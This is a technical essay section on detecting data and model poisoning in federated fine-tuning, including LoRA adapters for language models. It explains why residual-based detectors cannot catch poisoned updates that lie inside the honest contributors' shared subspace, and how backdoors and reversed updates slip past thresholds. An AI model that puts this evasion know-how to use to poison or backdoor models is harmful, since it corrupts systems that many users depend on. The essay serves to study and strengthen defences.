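Honest contributors with unusual data are likely to be flagged because of the same data that makes them useful. A hospital that treats many patients with a rare disease has examples that no other hospital can supply. Contributors who write in a rare language may need changes to parts of the model that others hardly alter. If these contributors outnumber poisoners, most alarms will be false. For example, if a consortium of 100 includes two poisoners and five honest members with unusual data, and the server flags all seven, five of the seven alarms are false.

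Excluding these contributors can do damage that barely shows in overall accuracy. Suppose two of 100 contributors write in Welsh, and 2 per cent of the test questions are in Welsh. If the server drops both contributors and accuracy on the Welsh questions falls by 30 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 points. The server would need to test Welsh separately to detect the harm.

Reducing a contributor's weight is gentler than excluding them, but the effect can still be severe. Under Robust-HDP's rule, a contributor whose column in $S$ is three times as long as everyone else's receives a ninth of the weight that each of the others gets. A hospital with a strict privacy policy and unusual patients could lose influence for both reasons, since the noise it adds for privacy and the differences in its data both lengthen its column.

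In tests where contributors had the same batch size and privacy level but different amounts of data, Robust-HDP gave slightly more weight to those with less data. In four of five privacy settings, the contributor with the least data reached higher accuracy with Robust-HDP than with weighting by dataset size.

More contributors of the same kind would help the server recognise a minority. If two more hospitals with similar patients joined, an isolated residual would become a direction that several contributors share. If no such contributors are available, the server's operator can ask the contributor what is unusual about their data and check whether the update improves the model on relevant examples. An improvement would explain the residual, but the update could still contain a backdoor.

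### Amplifying the wrong contributor

FedRPCA protects unusual knowledge better than exclusion does, but it would also protect sparse poison. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues did not test it with poisoned contributors, so the size of the risk in real training is unknown. The formula for $\beta$ gives some indication, because multiplying the average of $S$ by $\|M\mathbf{1}\|/\|S\mathbf{1}\|$ makes it the same length as the entire FedAvg update, however small it was originally.

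In the toy matrix, FedAvg produces (4.5, 6, 1.25), so the poison moves the third weight by 1.25. FedRPCA's formula gives a $\beta$ of about 6.1 and an update of (4.5, 6, 7.6), so the poisoned weight changes more than either of the others. With real contributors, the poison would be amplified less, because honest individual knowledge would also enter $S$ and lower $\beta$. $\beta$ is largest when the sparse part is a small share of the total, which Jhunjhunwala and colleagues found to be typical of early rounds.

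A server using FedRPCA could cap $\beta$ and limit the length of any one contributor's column in $S$ before averaging. This would keep a single poisoner from dominating the amplified part, but it would also amplify a lone specialist's knowledge less. Removing every contributor with a long column before averaging would be safer, but it would discard the specialist knowledge that FedRPCA is meant to amplify.

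Robust-HDP has the opposite weakness, because it gives the most weight to contributors with the shortest columns in $S$. In the experiment with 60 contributors and different batch sizes, one contributor received a weight of nearly 0.18, about eleven times an equal share. A poisoned update would receive the same weight if its column in $S$ were equally short.

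## Poison that lies inside the shared subspace

A column in $S$ can be short even though the update it came from is large and harmful. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) assumed otherwise in an early paper on this kind of detection, *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct normal updates, and in each round the server rejected every update whose reconstruction error was above that round's average. They reasoned that an adversary has to send an update very different from normal ones to do much damage, so malicious contributors "either have very limited impact or become obvious to get caught".

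That reasoning equates a large change with a large reconstruction error. When the server reconstructs updates by projecting them onto a subspace, the error is the length of the residual, which is zero for any update inside the subspace, however large the update is.

### Why no threshold works

If $P$ is the projection onto the shared subspace, an update $x$ has residual $x - Px$. The server flags a contributor if this residual is longer than a threshold $\tau$.

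The test uses nothing else about the update. If $v$ is any vector in the shared subspace, then $Pv = v$, and adding $v$ to an update leaves its residual unchanged:

$$(x+v) - P(x+v) = x - Px .$$

Some vectors in the shared subspace are harmful. The subspace contains the directions in which honest contributors move the model, and it also contains the opposite directions, because a subspace includes every multiple of its vectors. If moving the model in one direction improves it, moving it in the opposite direction will usually make it worse.

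So no threshold on the residual can separate this poison from honest updates. Without noise, the poisoned update has a residual of zero, and a threshold low enough to flag zero would flag everyone. With noise, its residual is small, as it is for honest updates. If the noise is also similar, a threshold that catches the poisoned update 5 per cent of the time also flags 5 per cent of honest contributors. A better decomposition algorithm would not help, because even a server that knows the shared subspace exactly would have the same problem.

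The residuals of $x$ and $-x$ also have the same length, so the test cannot separate an honest update from its opposite. Li and colleagues did detect reversed updates, but their network is nonlinear, so it presumably learned where in the subspace honest updates tend to lie, which the residual does not measure.

### Five contributors on one line

Suppose the shared direction is (1, 0, 0), and four honest contributors send (1, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0), (3, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0). If a fifth contributor sends (2, 0, 3), the residual is (0, 0, 3), and any threshold below 3 flags it. If the fifth contributor sends (−5, 0, 0) instead, the residual is zero and the update passes, although it lowers the plain average along the shared direction from 2.5 to 1.

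Outlier Pursuit gives the same results in both cases. At $\lambda = 0.75$ it flags only the fifth contributor in the first case and nobody in the second. With $\lambda$ between about 0.59 and 0.67 it would flag (−5, 0, 0), but only because that is the longest column. It would also flag an honest (5, 0, 0) at the same values of $\lambda$, since neither of its penalties changes when a column changes sign. If the poisoner sent (−4, 0, 0), no value of $\lambda$ would separate that column from the honest (4, 0, 0).

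In CLAIR, the fifth contributor's differences from the other four are 6, 7, 8 and 9 times the shared direction, so all four residuals are zero and the vote to keep this contributor is unanimous.

The poisoned update even strengthens the evidence for the shared direction. The four honest updates have a singular value of 5.5 along it, and adding (−5, 0, 0) raises this to 7.4. If the server ranks contributors by residual, the poisoner is among the least suspicious, and an honest contributor who sent (3, 0.2, 0), with a little noise in the second weight, would look more suspicious.

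### What the recovery theorems exclude

The theorems behind these methods assume that no poison lies entirely inside the shared subspace. Xu and colleagues call a corrupted point in the true subspace "unidentifiable" and require every corrupted column to lie at least partly outside it. This assumption is standard for column-wise methods. For example, *Closed-Form, Provable, and Robust PCA via Leverage Statistics and Innovation Search* (2021) defines an outlier as a column that does not lie entirely in the subspace of the other columns.

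Xu and colleagues also observe that if Outlier Pursuit succeeds with some set of outliers, it still succeeds after any of them become "non-outliers", which they define as points in the column space of $L_0$. Under that definition, the contributor who sends (−5, 0, 0) is a non-outlier, just like the honest contributors.

Calling the poison "unidentifiable" is a stronger claim than saying that the residual test fails. If the server assumes only that honest updates lie in a low-dimensional subspace, the matrix is equally consistent with five honest contributors and with four honest contributors and one poisoner. No algorithm can tell these cases apart without further information, such as an assumption about where in the subspace honest updates lie. The tests that can still work rely on an assumption of this kind.

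He and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for stacked pairwise differences. Let $P_A$ be the projection onto the shared row space, and let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of pairs that include a contaminated contributor. They define the shiftable subspace as

$$\mathcal{M} = \{X : X P_A = X \ \text{and}\ X \text{ is zero in every block outside } \mathcal{I}\}.$$

As with PCP and a corrupted column, any $X$ in $\mathcal{M}$ can move between $L_0$ and $S_0$ without changing their sum. When the fifth contributor sends (2, 0, 3), the first contributor's update minus the fifth's is (−1, 0, −3). The −1 could belong to either $L$ or $S$, but the −3 has to be in $S$. When the fifth contributor sends (−5, 0, 0), the difference is (6, 0, 0), and all of it could belong to either part.

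CLAIR's residuals are the same for every valid split because they exclude everything inside the shared row space. They therefore also exclude the poison, which lies in that space.

CLAIR's detection theorem therefore needs a separation condition. Write $W_j$ for contributor $j$'s true adapted weights. The condition is that

$$\beta_{\min} = \min_{j \text{ honest},\ k \text{ contaminated}} \left\|(W_j - W_k)(I - P_A)\right\|_F$$

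is greater than zero. If the honest row spaces agree exactly, the honest contributor's update has no component outside the shared row space, so $\beta_{\min}$ is the length of the shortest residual among the contaminated contributors. In the example it is 3 when the fifth contributor sends (2, 0, 3) and 0 when they send (−5, 0, 0).

He and colleagues count any contributor who shares the row space as benign, so a poisoner who uses the shared $A$ with a harmful $B$ counts as benign. When its other conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that CLAIR will keep this poisoner.

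### A mild condition for accidents

He and colleagues call the condition $\beta_{\min} > 0$ "mild", which is fair for contamination that happens by chance. The chance that a random update leaves no residual is zero. On average, a fraction $r/p$ of its squared length lies in the shared row space, where $r$ is the dimension of that space and $p$ is the number of columns in the weight matrix. In their largest simulations, with $r = 2$ and $p = 50$, that is 4 per cent. In a layer of 8,192 by 8,192 weights with $r = 16$, it is 0.2 per cent, so nearly all of a random update would show up in the residual.

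The condition also suits what CLAIR is for. If $C$ is the set of contributors kept and $\hat W_j$ is the estimate of contributor $j$'s weights, CLAIR's final refinement step simplifies to

$$\tilde W_k = \hat W_k P_A + \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} \hat W_j (I - P_A).$$

Each contributor keeps their own weights inside the shared row space and averages with the others only outside it. Suppose the base weights in the five-contributor example are (10, 10, 10), so the first contributor has (11, 10, 10) and the poisoner has (5, 10, 10). After refinement the first contributor still has (11, 10, 10), because the poisoner differs from the others only in the part that CLAIR does not average. If the server has the right subspace, poison inside it cannot change anyone else's weights through refinement.

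A server that builds one joint model does not have this protection. If it uses CLAIR's vote to choose contributors and then averages their complete updates, the poison enters the average at full weight.

The adversary chooses the poisoned update, so the size of $\beta_{\min}$ is not a matter of chance. An update with no residual makes $\beta_{\min}$ zero, even if a random process would be unlikely to produce one. Calling the condition mild in this setting assumes that the adversary doesn't know about the test or can't construct an update that passes it.

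### When every update has the same row space

In FFA-LoRA, nobody has to try to satisfy the test, because every update has the form $BA_0$, where $A_0$ is the frozen factor. If $P$ is the projection onto the row space of $A_0$,

$$BA_0(I - P) = 0 \quad \text{for every } B.$$

Even a contributor who filled $B$ with random numbers would pass. CLAIR could recover the shared row space perfectly if the honest $B$ factors varied enough, but the server already knows that space from $A_0$.

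Freezing $A$ still has benefits. *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), which proposed the method, shows that it removes the error from averaging the two factors separately and halves the amount of communication. Freezing $A$ also stops LoRA from amplifying the noise added for privacy. When contributors add noise to both factors, the product includes a term in which one factor's noise multiplies the other's. With $A$ frozen, the noisy update is $(B + \xi)A_0$, where $\xi$ is the noise in $B$. This update has no residual either, so the row-space test cannot even find contributors whose updates are mostly noise.

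Freezing $A$ restricts what an adversary can send. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) proves that the model can never leave the set of weights whose difference from $W_0$ has rows in the row space of $A_0$, so it stays at least a fixed distance from any target outside that set. *FedLoVA* (2026) lists this as a drawback of FFA-LoRA, because the best solution may lie outside the set. An adversary's preferred solution may lie outside it too. But all the useful changes honest contributors make are inside the set, so an adversary can undo them without leaving it.

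Ordinary federated LoRA may be close to this extreme, because Ban and Ji found that training hardly changes the direction of $A$. They did not train on poisoned data, though, so we don't know how large a residual it would leave.

In all these cases, any evidence of poisoning is mostly in $B$. A server can flatten each $B$ factor into a column of a matrix and decompose that matrix, but this works only if honest $B$ factors share a low-dimensional subspace. Guo and colleagues found that $B$ factors grow less alike as contributors' data differ more. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) instead trains a classifier on labelled benign and malicious changes in $B$, so it does not depend on a residual.

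### How SpectralKrum fared against seven kinds of contributor behaviour

In *SpectralKrum*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested a residual-based defence against several attacks, some of which they expected to stay inside the subspace. Their method estimates the subspace from past rounds instead of the current one. The server stores the last 50 combined updates and finds the main directions in which they vary. It projects each new update onto these directions and applies Krum there, keeping the updates that are closest to their neighbours. It then discards any whose residual is longer than those of 98 per cent of the stored updates, and averages the rest.

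The researchers trained a small image classifier with about 10,000 weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs in ten classes. They divided the data among 100 contributors so unevenly that some had only a few classes. Ten contributors took part in each round. The experiments covered more than 56,000 training rounds and compared SpectralKrum with eight other ways of combining updates in seven scenarios, one of which had no attack.

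The table gives the average percentage accuracy over all rounds with two attackers. It includes SpectralKrum and the four other methods with the highest overall averages. DnC-PMF also looks for unusual updates in a low-dimensional subspace, and Multi-Krum averages several of the updates that Krum ranks highest. The trimmed mean drops the most extreme values of each weight, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates.

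| Scenario | SpectralKrum | DnC-PMF | Multi-Krum | Trimmed mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 44.5 | 51.6 | 51.7 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Sign-flip: reversed updates | 49.7 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 52.1 |
| Label-flip: training on wrong labels | 39.0 | 50.5 | 50.4 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Min-max: deviation within the honest spread | 48.7 | 50.9 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 56.4 |
| Semantic backdoor | 47.2 | 51.2 | 50.7 | 55.5 | 57.5 |
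| Buffer-drift: gradual shift of the subspace | 47.5 | 49.8 | 47.5 | 53.2 | 54.7 |
| Adaptive-steer: residual kept in the normal range | 49.7 | 51.1 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 39.6 |

Tripathi and colleagues conclude that SpectralKrum helps when an attack leaves an unusual residual, but not when the malicious update lies in the honest subspace. They put label-flipping and min-max attacks in the second group, where they say the residual check "provides no signal".

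The label-flipping result matters most here because the attackers trained normally on mislabelled data, without trying to evade detection. A careless annotator or a faulty script can also mislabel data, so a contributor can unintentionally submit a poisoned update that lies inside the shared subspace.

For a single linear layer, the gradient from one example is $g x^\top$, where $x$ is the layer's input and $g$ measures the error in its output. The label affects $g$ but not $x$, so in the first training step, wrong labels alone cannot add a new direction to the row space. For example, if the input is (3, 4, 0) and the correct label gives an error of 1, the gradient is (3, 4, 0). If a wrong label gives an error of −1, the gradient is (−3, −4, 0), which lies on the same line. A backdoor trigger changes the input and could add a new direction, although Tripathi and colleagues expect backdoors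 to have small residuals too.

The table supports their conclusion less clearly than the text suggests. SpectralKrum scored 18 points below the geometric median under label-flipping, but it was already 13 points behind with no attack, so most of the gap isn't due to poison. SpectralKrum also scored higher under five of the six attacks than with no attack. Attackers are unlikely to have improved the defence, so differences of about five points may reflect chance or which honest updates it discarded. The drop in SpectralKrum's accuracy from no attack to label-flipping was only slightly larger, at 5.5 points.

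The results against adaptive-steer are also weaker than Tripathi and colleagues suggest. They write that SpectralKrum "matches or exceeds" DnC-PMF and Multi-Krum under adaptive-steer and buffer-drift. In their table, it is behind DnC-PMF by 1.4 points under adaptive-steer and 2.3 points under buffer-drift. Under adaptive-steer, it is also 1.2 points behind Multi-Krum, though 10 points ahead of the geometric median. Since Multi-Krum, which uses no subspace, did slightly better, the residual check may have contributed little.

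If attackers send exact reversals, the residual check cannot explain the sign-flip result, because a reversed update has a residual of the same length as the original. The Krum step is the more likely explanation, since it compares positions inside the subspace.

Two details of the method may also have affected the results. If every update that Krum selects fails the residual check, SpectralKrum keeps the one with the smallest residual, which favours poison inside the subspace. The published default settings call for 50 directions, but trimming leaves only 40 stored updates to compute them from. The method falls back to a coordinate-wise median in that case, so the actual runs presumably used different settings.

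These experiments measured the accuracy of the final combination, so they do not show how often the residual check caught an attacker. They also did not include language models or LoRA adapters. Detection may well be harder for language models because, according to *FedLNS* (2026), honest updates to them vary substantially and this variation can hide malicious changes.

### What the adversary has to know

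This problem arose earlier in power grids, where control centres look for bad meter readings by measuring how far they depart from a linear model of the grid (the residual). Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that adding false data that lies in the model's column space does not change the residual, so the altered readings pass whenever the originals would have.

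An attacker who doesn't know the subspace can estimate it from the measurements, as Kim, Tong and Thomas (2014) showed in *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation*. The earlier attack by Liu and colleagues required the grid's configuration, which they acknowledged is generally hard to obtain.

In federated fine-tuning, the server gives much of this information to every contributor. Under FFA-LoRA, everyone has $A_0$. Under FedSA-LoRA, the server broadcasts the averaged $A$ after each round, as Ban and Ji describe. In ordinary federated LoRA, it broadcasts both factors. A contributor who has trained honestly also has at least one update in or near the shared subspace. Keeping the details of the test secret doesn't help much, because a residual of zero is below any positive threshold. Li and colleagues argued that attackers could not plan around their threshold because the server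 calculated it only after receiving all the updates, but an attacker with a residual of zero doesn't need to predict it.

The objection is stronger when contributors train from separate random starts, submit their finished adapters once, and do not see one another's work, because an adversary then has little information about the subspace. But the honest contributors' adapters also have less in common, so the server may not find a useful shared subspace.

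The objection is also stronger against an adversary who controls only the training data, because that adversary cannot choose the residual. However, label-flipping suggests that the residual can still be small.

A second objection is that imperfect knowledge leaves a residual. If an update of length $\ell$ makes an angle $\theta$ with the shared subspace, its residual has length $\ell \sin\theta$, so it passes as long as

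$$\ell \le \frac{\tau}{\sin\theta}.$$

With a threshold of 1, an adversary whose direction is off by 30 degrees can send an undetected update of length up to 2. If the direction is off by only 6 degrees, the limit rises to about 9.6, more than twice the length of the longest honest update in the five-contributor example. The adversary's imperfect knowledge therefore limits the size of the poison, but the server may still fail to detect it.

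In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010) made the similar point that an attacker with an outdated model of a power grid may get small changes past the detector but not large ones. But when they tested such attacks on advanced control software, using a simulated network with 14 substations, very large corruptions went undetected. They also found that protecting some of the meters made the attacks much harder, because an attacker has to change several readings consistently. A server has no direct equivalent of a protected meter when a contributor controls every number in the update.

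The server can reduce the room for poison by lowering $\tau$ or by counting fewer directions as shared. Either change would also make it flag more honest contributors.

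## How much harm fits inside the shared subspace

An update can pass the residual test and still do little damage. The damage depends on what a change inside the subspace can make the model do and on how the server combines the update with the others.

### One linear layer

Suppose the honest adapters share a row space, and let the rows of $A$ be $r$ perpendicular unit vectors that span it. An update without a residual then has the form $CA$, where $C$ can be any matrix with $r$ columns. For an input $x$, it changes the layer's output by

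$$(CA)x = C(Ax).$$

The adversary can choose $C$ freely, but the change depends on $x$ only through the $r$ numbers in $Ax$. If $A$ maps an input to zero, the update has no effect on it.

For example, let $A = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, so that the input (3, 4, 0) gives $Ax = 5$. A trigger that adds (0, 0, 1) or (4, −3, 0) to the input leaves $Ax$ at 5, so no choice of $C$ makes this layer's update respond to either trigger. A trigger that adds (1, 0, 0) raises $Ax$ to 5.6, so the update can respond to it.

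A trigger in a random direction usually has some component in the row space of $A$, but in a large layer that component is small. On average, it contains a fraction $r/p$ of the trigger's squared length, the same as for a random update. With $r = 8$ and $p = 4{,}096$ inputs to the layer, that is 0.2 per cent of the squared length, or about 4.4 per cent of the length.

The adversary can make up for a faint signal with a larger $C$, but this also changes the output more on ordinary inputs. To move the output by 1 when a trigger of length 1 appears, $C$ has to magnify the signal about 23 times. An ordinary input of the same length in a random direction then typically moves the output by 0.35. The response to the trigger is thus only about $\sqrt{r} \approx 2.8$ times the typical response to other inputs. An update that could use all 4,096 directions could match the trigger exactly, which would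 raise the ratio to 64. A backdoor with a random trigger would therefore be hard to hide inside the subspace, at least in one linear layer.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, reached a compatible conclusion about training on poisoned data. Their theory and experiments both indicate that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning. They analysed how strongly training on one input affects a very wide network's output on another. When a layer is fully fine-tuned, the effect depends on the inner product of the two inputs $x$ and $x'$. With LoRA, it depends on the inner product of $Ax$ and $Ax'$, so differences that $A$ removes have no influence. In the theory, LoRA's advantage disappears if $r$ equals the full input width and $A$ starts with a particular variance.

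However, Liang and colleagues also found LoRA more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, which lowers general performance. The linear-layer analysis does not rule out this damage. Honest updates also act through $Ax$, so an adversary who reverses one affects the same inputs that honest training had improved.

### Triggers that the shared features can detect

The 0.2 per cent figure assumes a random trigger, but the adversary chooses the trigger and may pick a natural feature of the input, such as a car being green. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a semantic backdoor. If honest contributors need the same feature for their own task, a trained $A$ probably responds to it.

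Ban and Ji found that training may hardly move $A$ from its random starting values, but this doesn't make the server safer. A random $A$ keeps about 0.2 per cent of the squared length of any fixed direction, including the directions of useful features. Honest fine-tuning still works with such an $A$, even in FFA-LoRA, where $A$ never changes, so the small fraction cannot be enough to stop an adversary from training a backdoor through the same $A$.

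The single-layer analysis also leaves out the rest of the network. If $A$ removes a trigger in one layer, the pretrained weights $W_0$ still process it, and the nonlinear steps that follow mix it with other features. By the next layer, the trigger may have altered a feature that that layer's $A$ responds to. In a model with 32 layers and adapters on four matrices in each, a trigger would have no effect only if all 128 $A$ factors removed nearly all of it.

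There is some evidence that harmful and useful training change a model in similar directions. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compares the main directions of the weight changes from safety training, fine-tuning on harmful data and fine-tuning on mathematics problems. The harmful and mathematical updates overlapped most. The overlap was only partial, so a harmful update could still leave a residual, but the server cannot rely on harmful updates having distinct directions.

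A very small subspace can also be enough for serious harm. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes earlier work that produced emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice, makes a model misbehave more broadly. That work used a single rank-1 adapter, which responds to its input through only one number, although its scaling factor was large (256). *An Emergent Mirage* questions how robust the phenomenon is. The adapter's direction also came from training on harmful data, so the result does not show that a direction shared by honest contributors would work as well.

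### What the average passes on

FedAvg does not depend on residuals. With equal weights, adding an update $x$ to make $N$ in total moves the average by $(x - m)/N$, where $m$ is the mean of the others. In the five-contributor example, the poisoner's update of −5 moves the average by (−5 − 2.5)/5 = −1.5, from 2.5 to 1. If the poisoner sent −10, the average would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the round.

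Unequal weights can make this worse, because the server may have to rely on contributors to report how many examples they used. If the poisoner claimed as many examples as the four honest contributors combined, its weight would be one half and the average would be −1.25. FedRPCA averages the low-rank part in the usual way, so any poison that PCP places there has the same effect as under FedAvg.

Other rules limit the damage without identifying anyone. The median of the five updates is 2, and it would still be 2 if the poisoner sent −500. If the server capped every update's length at the median length, 3, the average would be 1.2 with either the original poisoned update or −500.

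A median also suppresses honest differences between contributors. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) consider an odd number of contributors whose values alternate between −1 and 1. The mean is close to zero, but the median is −1 or 1. They also trained a digit classifier with 20 contributors, all honest, whose data were unbalanced and differed between contributors. Plain averaging reached 98.8 per cent accuracy, and the coordinate-wise median reached 80.4 per cent.

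An attacker can exploit this weakness by copying an honest contributor, which gives that contributor's data too much influence. The copy has the same residual as the original. The server might notice exact duplicates, but it could not tell from the updates which contributor was honest. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this attack with five attackers among 25 contributors whose data differed. The second column of results adds their remedy, bucketing, in which the server averages random pairs of updates before applying the rule.

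| Combination rule | Accuracy under copying (%) | With bucketing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Centred clipping starts from a guess at the average and limits how far each update, however long, can pull the result away from it. It did almost as well here as plain averaging, which has no such limit.

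### Why CLAIR does not spread the poison

CLAIR contains the poison because of how it combines the retained contributors' weights. Let $C$ now denote the set of retained contributors and $P$ the projection onto the estimated shared row space. He and colleagues define the refined weights of contributor $k$ as

$$\tilde W_k = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}\left[\hat W_j - (\hat W_j - \hat W_k)P\right].$$

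The server adjusts each contributor's weights to agree with those of contributor $k$ inside the subspace, and then averages the results. The simplified form in the previous section is a derivation from this formula. Expanding the bracket gives

$$\hat W_j - \hat W_jP + \hat W_kP = \hat W_j(I-P) + \hat W_kP .$$

The last term is the same for every $j$, so averaging changes only the parts outside the subspace. A poisoned update $\Delta$ inside the subspace contributes nothing to the average, however large it is, because $\Delta(I-P) = 0$.

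The protection depends on a good estimate of the subspace. If the estimate is off by an angle $\theta$, up to $\sin\theta$ times the length of the poison enters the sum over contributors, which the server then divides by $|C|$. The leak therefore grows in proportion to the length of the poison. For the update of length 5 among five contributors, an error of six degrees lets at most 0.10 into the average, whereas FedAvg's average moved by 1.5.

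This protection also prevents honest contributors from sharing what they learn inside the subspace. In the example, the contributor who sent 1 keeps an update of 1, and the one who sent 4 keeps 4.

He and colleagues describe the estimation error inside the subspace as irreducible, but they expect it to be small. If errors spread evenly over all $p$ input directions, only about $r/p$ of the squared error lies inside. When the errors also have the same distribution for every contributor and the server knows the subspace exactly, refinement leaves a fraction

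$$1 - \frac{(|C|-1)(p-r)}{|C|\,p}$$

of the squared error from local training. With 12 honest contributors, $p = 50$ and $r = 2$, as in their largest simulations, that is 12 per cent. The measured fall from 10.0 to 4.7, averaged over all 20 contributors, is about what the formula predicts if the eight contaminated ones keep their original errors.

The contributors in those simulations estimated every weight by least squares, so their errors spread over the whole matrix. With LoRA, much less of the error may lie outside the subspace. If everyone uses the same frozen $A$, their weights all match $W_0$ outside the row space of $A$, and refinement leaves $\hat W_k$ unchanged, so CLAIR neither improves nor harms the honest contributors' weights.

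If training hardly moves a common $A$, the result is similar, which may be why CLAIR gained so little over local training in the copying task. In the homogeneous version, averaging the nine honest contributors' weights gave an accuracy 0.69 percentage points higher than CLAIR's, so sharing inside the subspace would probably have helped. But in the heterogeneous version, the honest average was 0.94 points less accurate than CLAIR. Whether it is worth giving up that sharing depends on how similar the contributors' tasks are.

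### Residuals just below the threshold

An adversary can also leave a residual that is slightly too short to flag. Suppose the server retains $N$ contributors, $f$ of them poisoned, and no retained residual is longer than $\tau$. Even if all the poisoned residuals point the same way, they add at most

$$\frac{f}{N}\,\tau$$

to the part of the average outside the subspace. With five poisoned contributors in 100 and a threshold of 1, the average shifts by at most about 0.05 in one round.

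The residual test does not limit how far poisoned updates can move the average inside the subspace. The server could add a limit by shortening any update longer than $R$ to length $R$. The five poisoned contributors could then move the average by at most $2fR/N$. The factor of 2 covers the case where they reverse the honest direction. At $R = 5$ the limit is 0.5, ten times the limit outside the subspace.

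Even so, the smaller shift may be more useful for a backdoor, because an update outside the subspace can match a trigger that $A$ removes. Such an update can change the output strongly on triggered inputs and very little on others, and the length of the shift does not measure this selectivity.

The server must also set a high threshold when there are many weights, because their noise adds up. Suppose a column has 131,072 entries, like the flattened LoRA factors discussed earlier, and each entry has independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. A typical honest residual then has length $362\sigma$. If the threshold is 5 per cent higher, a contributor with the same noise can add a poison of length $116\sigma$ and still pass. The noise along any one direction is only about $\sigma$. Averaging 100 contributors reduces it to $0.1\sigma$, while five identical poisons still contribute $5.8\sigma$.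 A residual can therefore pass the threshold and still contain a strong signal in one direction.

Fenaux and colleagues argue for a general version of this limit, in which any detection or robust averaging method that accepts at least one update will also accept a backdoored one close enough to the honest updates. They adapted attacks to 13 existing defences and broke them with at most four malicious contributors out of 20. Their adversary was unusually powerful, since it knew the honest updates and the defence's parameters before sending its own updates.

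They also argue that fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor more easily if the poisoned updates are close to the honest ones. This is some reassurance about residuals below the threshold, but it does not apply to all poison inside the subspace, because an update with no residual can be very far from the honest average.

### The error that heterogeneity forces on every rule

A better detector could lower the threshold or find suspicious patterns inside the subspace, but some error would remain as long as honest contributors differ.

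Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and contributor $i$'s loss is $\frac12(\theta - a_i)^2$, which is smallest at $\theta = a_i$. Four contributors have $a_i = 0$ and the fifth has $a_i = 10$. The server knows that one of the five is poisoned. If the fifth is poisoned, the best model for the honest contributors is $\theta = 0$. But the fifth may be an honest specialist, and one of the other four a poisoner who copied the other three. The honest values are then 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the best model is $\theta = 2.5$.

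The server receives the same information in both cases, so it must choose the same $\theta$. Any choice is at least 1.25 away from one of the two optima, so the excess loss in that case is at least $\frac12 \times 1.25^2 = 0.78$. A more sensitive detector would not help, because the server can already detect that the fifth contributor is unusual but cannot determine whether to exclude them. Assuming a low-rank structure does not help either, since all five updates already lie on one line.

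Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this ambiguity limits every possible algorithm. Let $\delta$ be the poisoned share, let $\zeta^2$ bound the average squared distance between the honest gradients and their mean, and let $\mu$ be the minimum curvature of the honest losses. For any algorithm, there are losses for which the expected excess loss is at least a constant times $\delta\zeta^2/\mu$, regardless of how much computation or how many rounds it uses.

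Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, derived an explicit bound under a more realistic measure of heterogeneity. Let $\mathcal{L}_i$ be an honest contributor's loss and $\mathcal{L}_H$ the average honest loss. They assume that, for every $\theta$,

$$\text{average over honest } i \text{ of } \|\nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)-\nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\|^2 .$$

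$G$ covers disagreement that remains at the best joint model, and $B$ covers disagreement that grows with the average gradient. With $f$ poisoned contributors among $n$, an algorithm can guarantee an excess loss of $\varepsilon$ only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2 .$$

In the five-contributor example just given, $G^2$ is 18.75, $B$ is 0 and $\mu$ is 1, so the formula also gives 0.78.

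Heterogeneity therefore lowers the share of poisoned contributors that any rule can tolerate. The limit is half when $B = 0$, a quarter when $B^2 = 2$ and a tenth when $B^2 = 8$. Allouah and colleagues tested several robust rules with ten honest contributors, each of whom had images of only one digit. None of the rules converged once more than a quarter of all contributors were poisoned.

Good robust rules already come close to the bound. Allouah and colleagues measure a rule by a coefficient $\kappa$, which limits the squared error in its estimate of the honest average to $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. With gradient descent, the excess loss eventually falls to at most

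$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{2\mu(1-\kappa B^2)} ,$$

provided that $\kappa B^2 < 1$. The smallest possible $\kappa$ is $f/(n-2f)$, and at that value the guarantee is exactly four times the lower bound.

The choice of aggregation rule still matters. For five poisoned contributors in 100, the smallest possible $\kappa$ is 0.056. Formulas in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) give 0.12 for a form of centred clipping and 4.5 for the geometric median. These are worst-case guarantees, so the difference in practice may be smaller.

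Gaucher and colleagues also note that gradient descent can reach the best possible error, up to a constant factor, without tracking contributors between rounds. So if the gradients are exact, a detector that keeps a history of each contributor can improve the worst-case error by at most a constant factor. If the gradients are noisy, a history helps by averaging out the noise.

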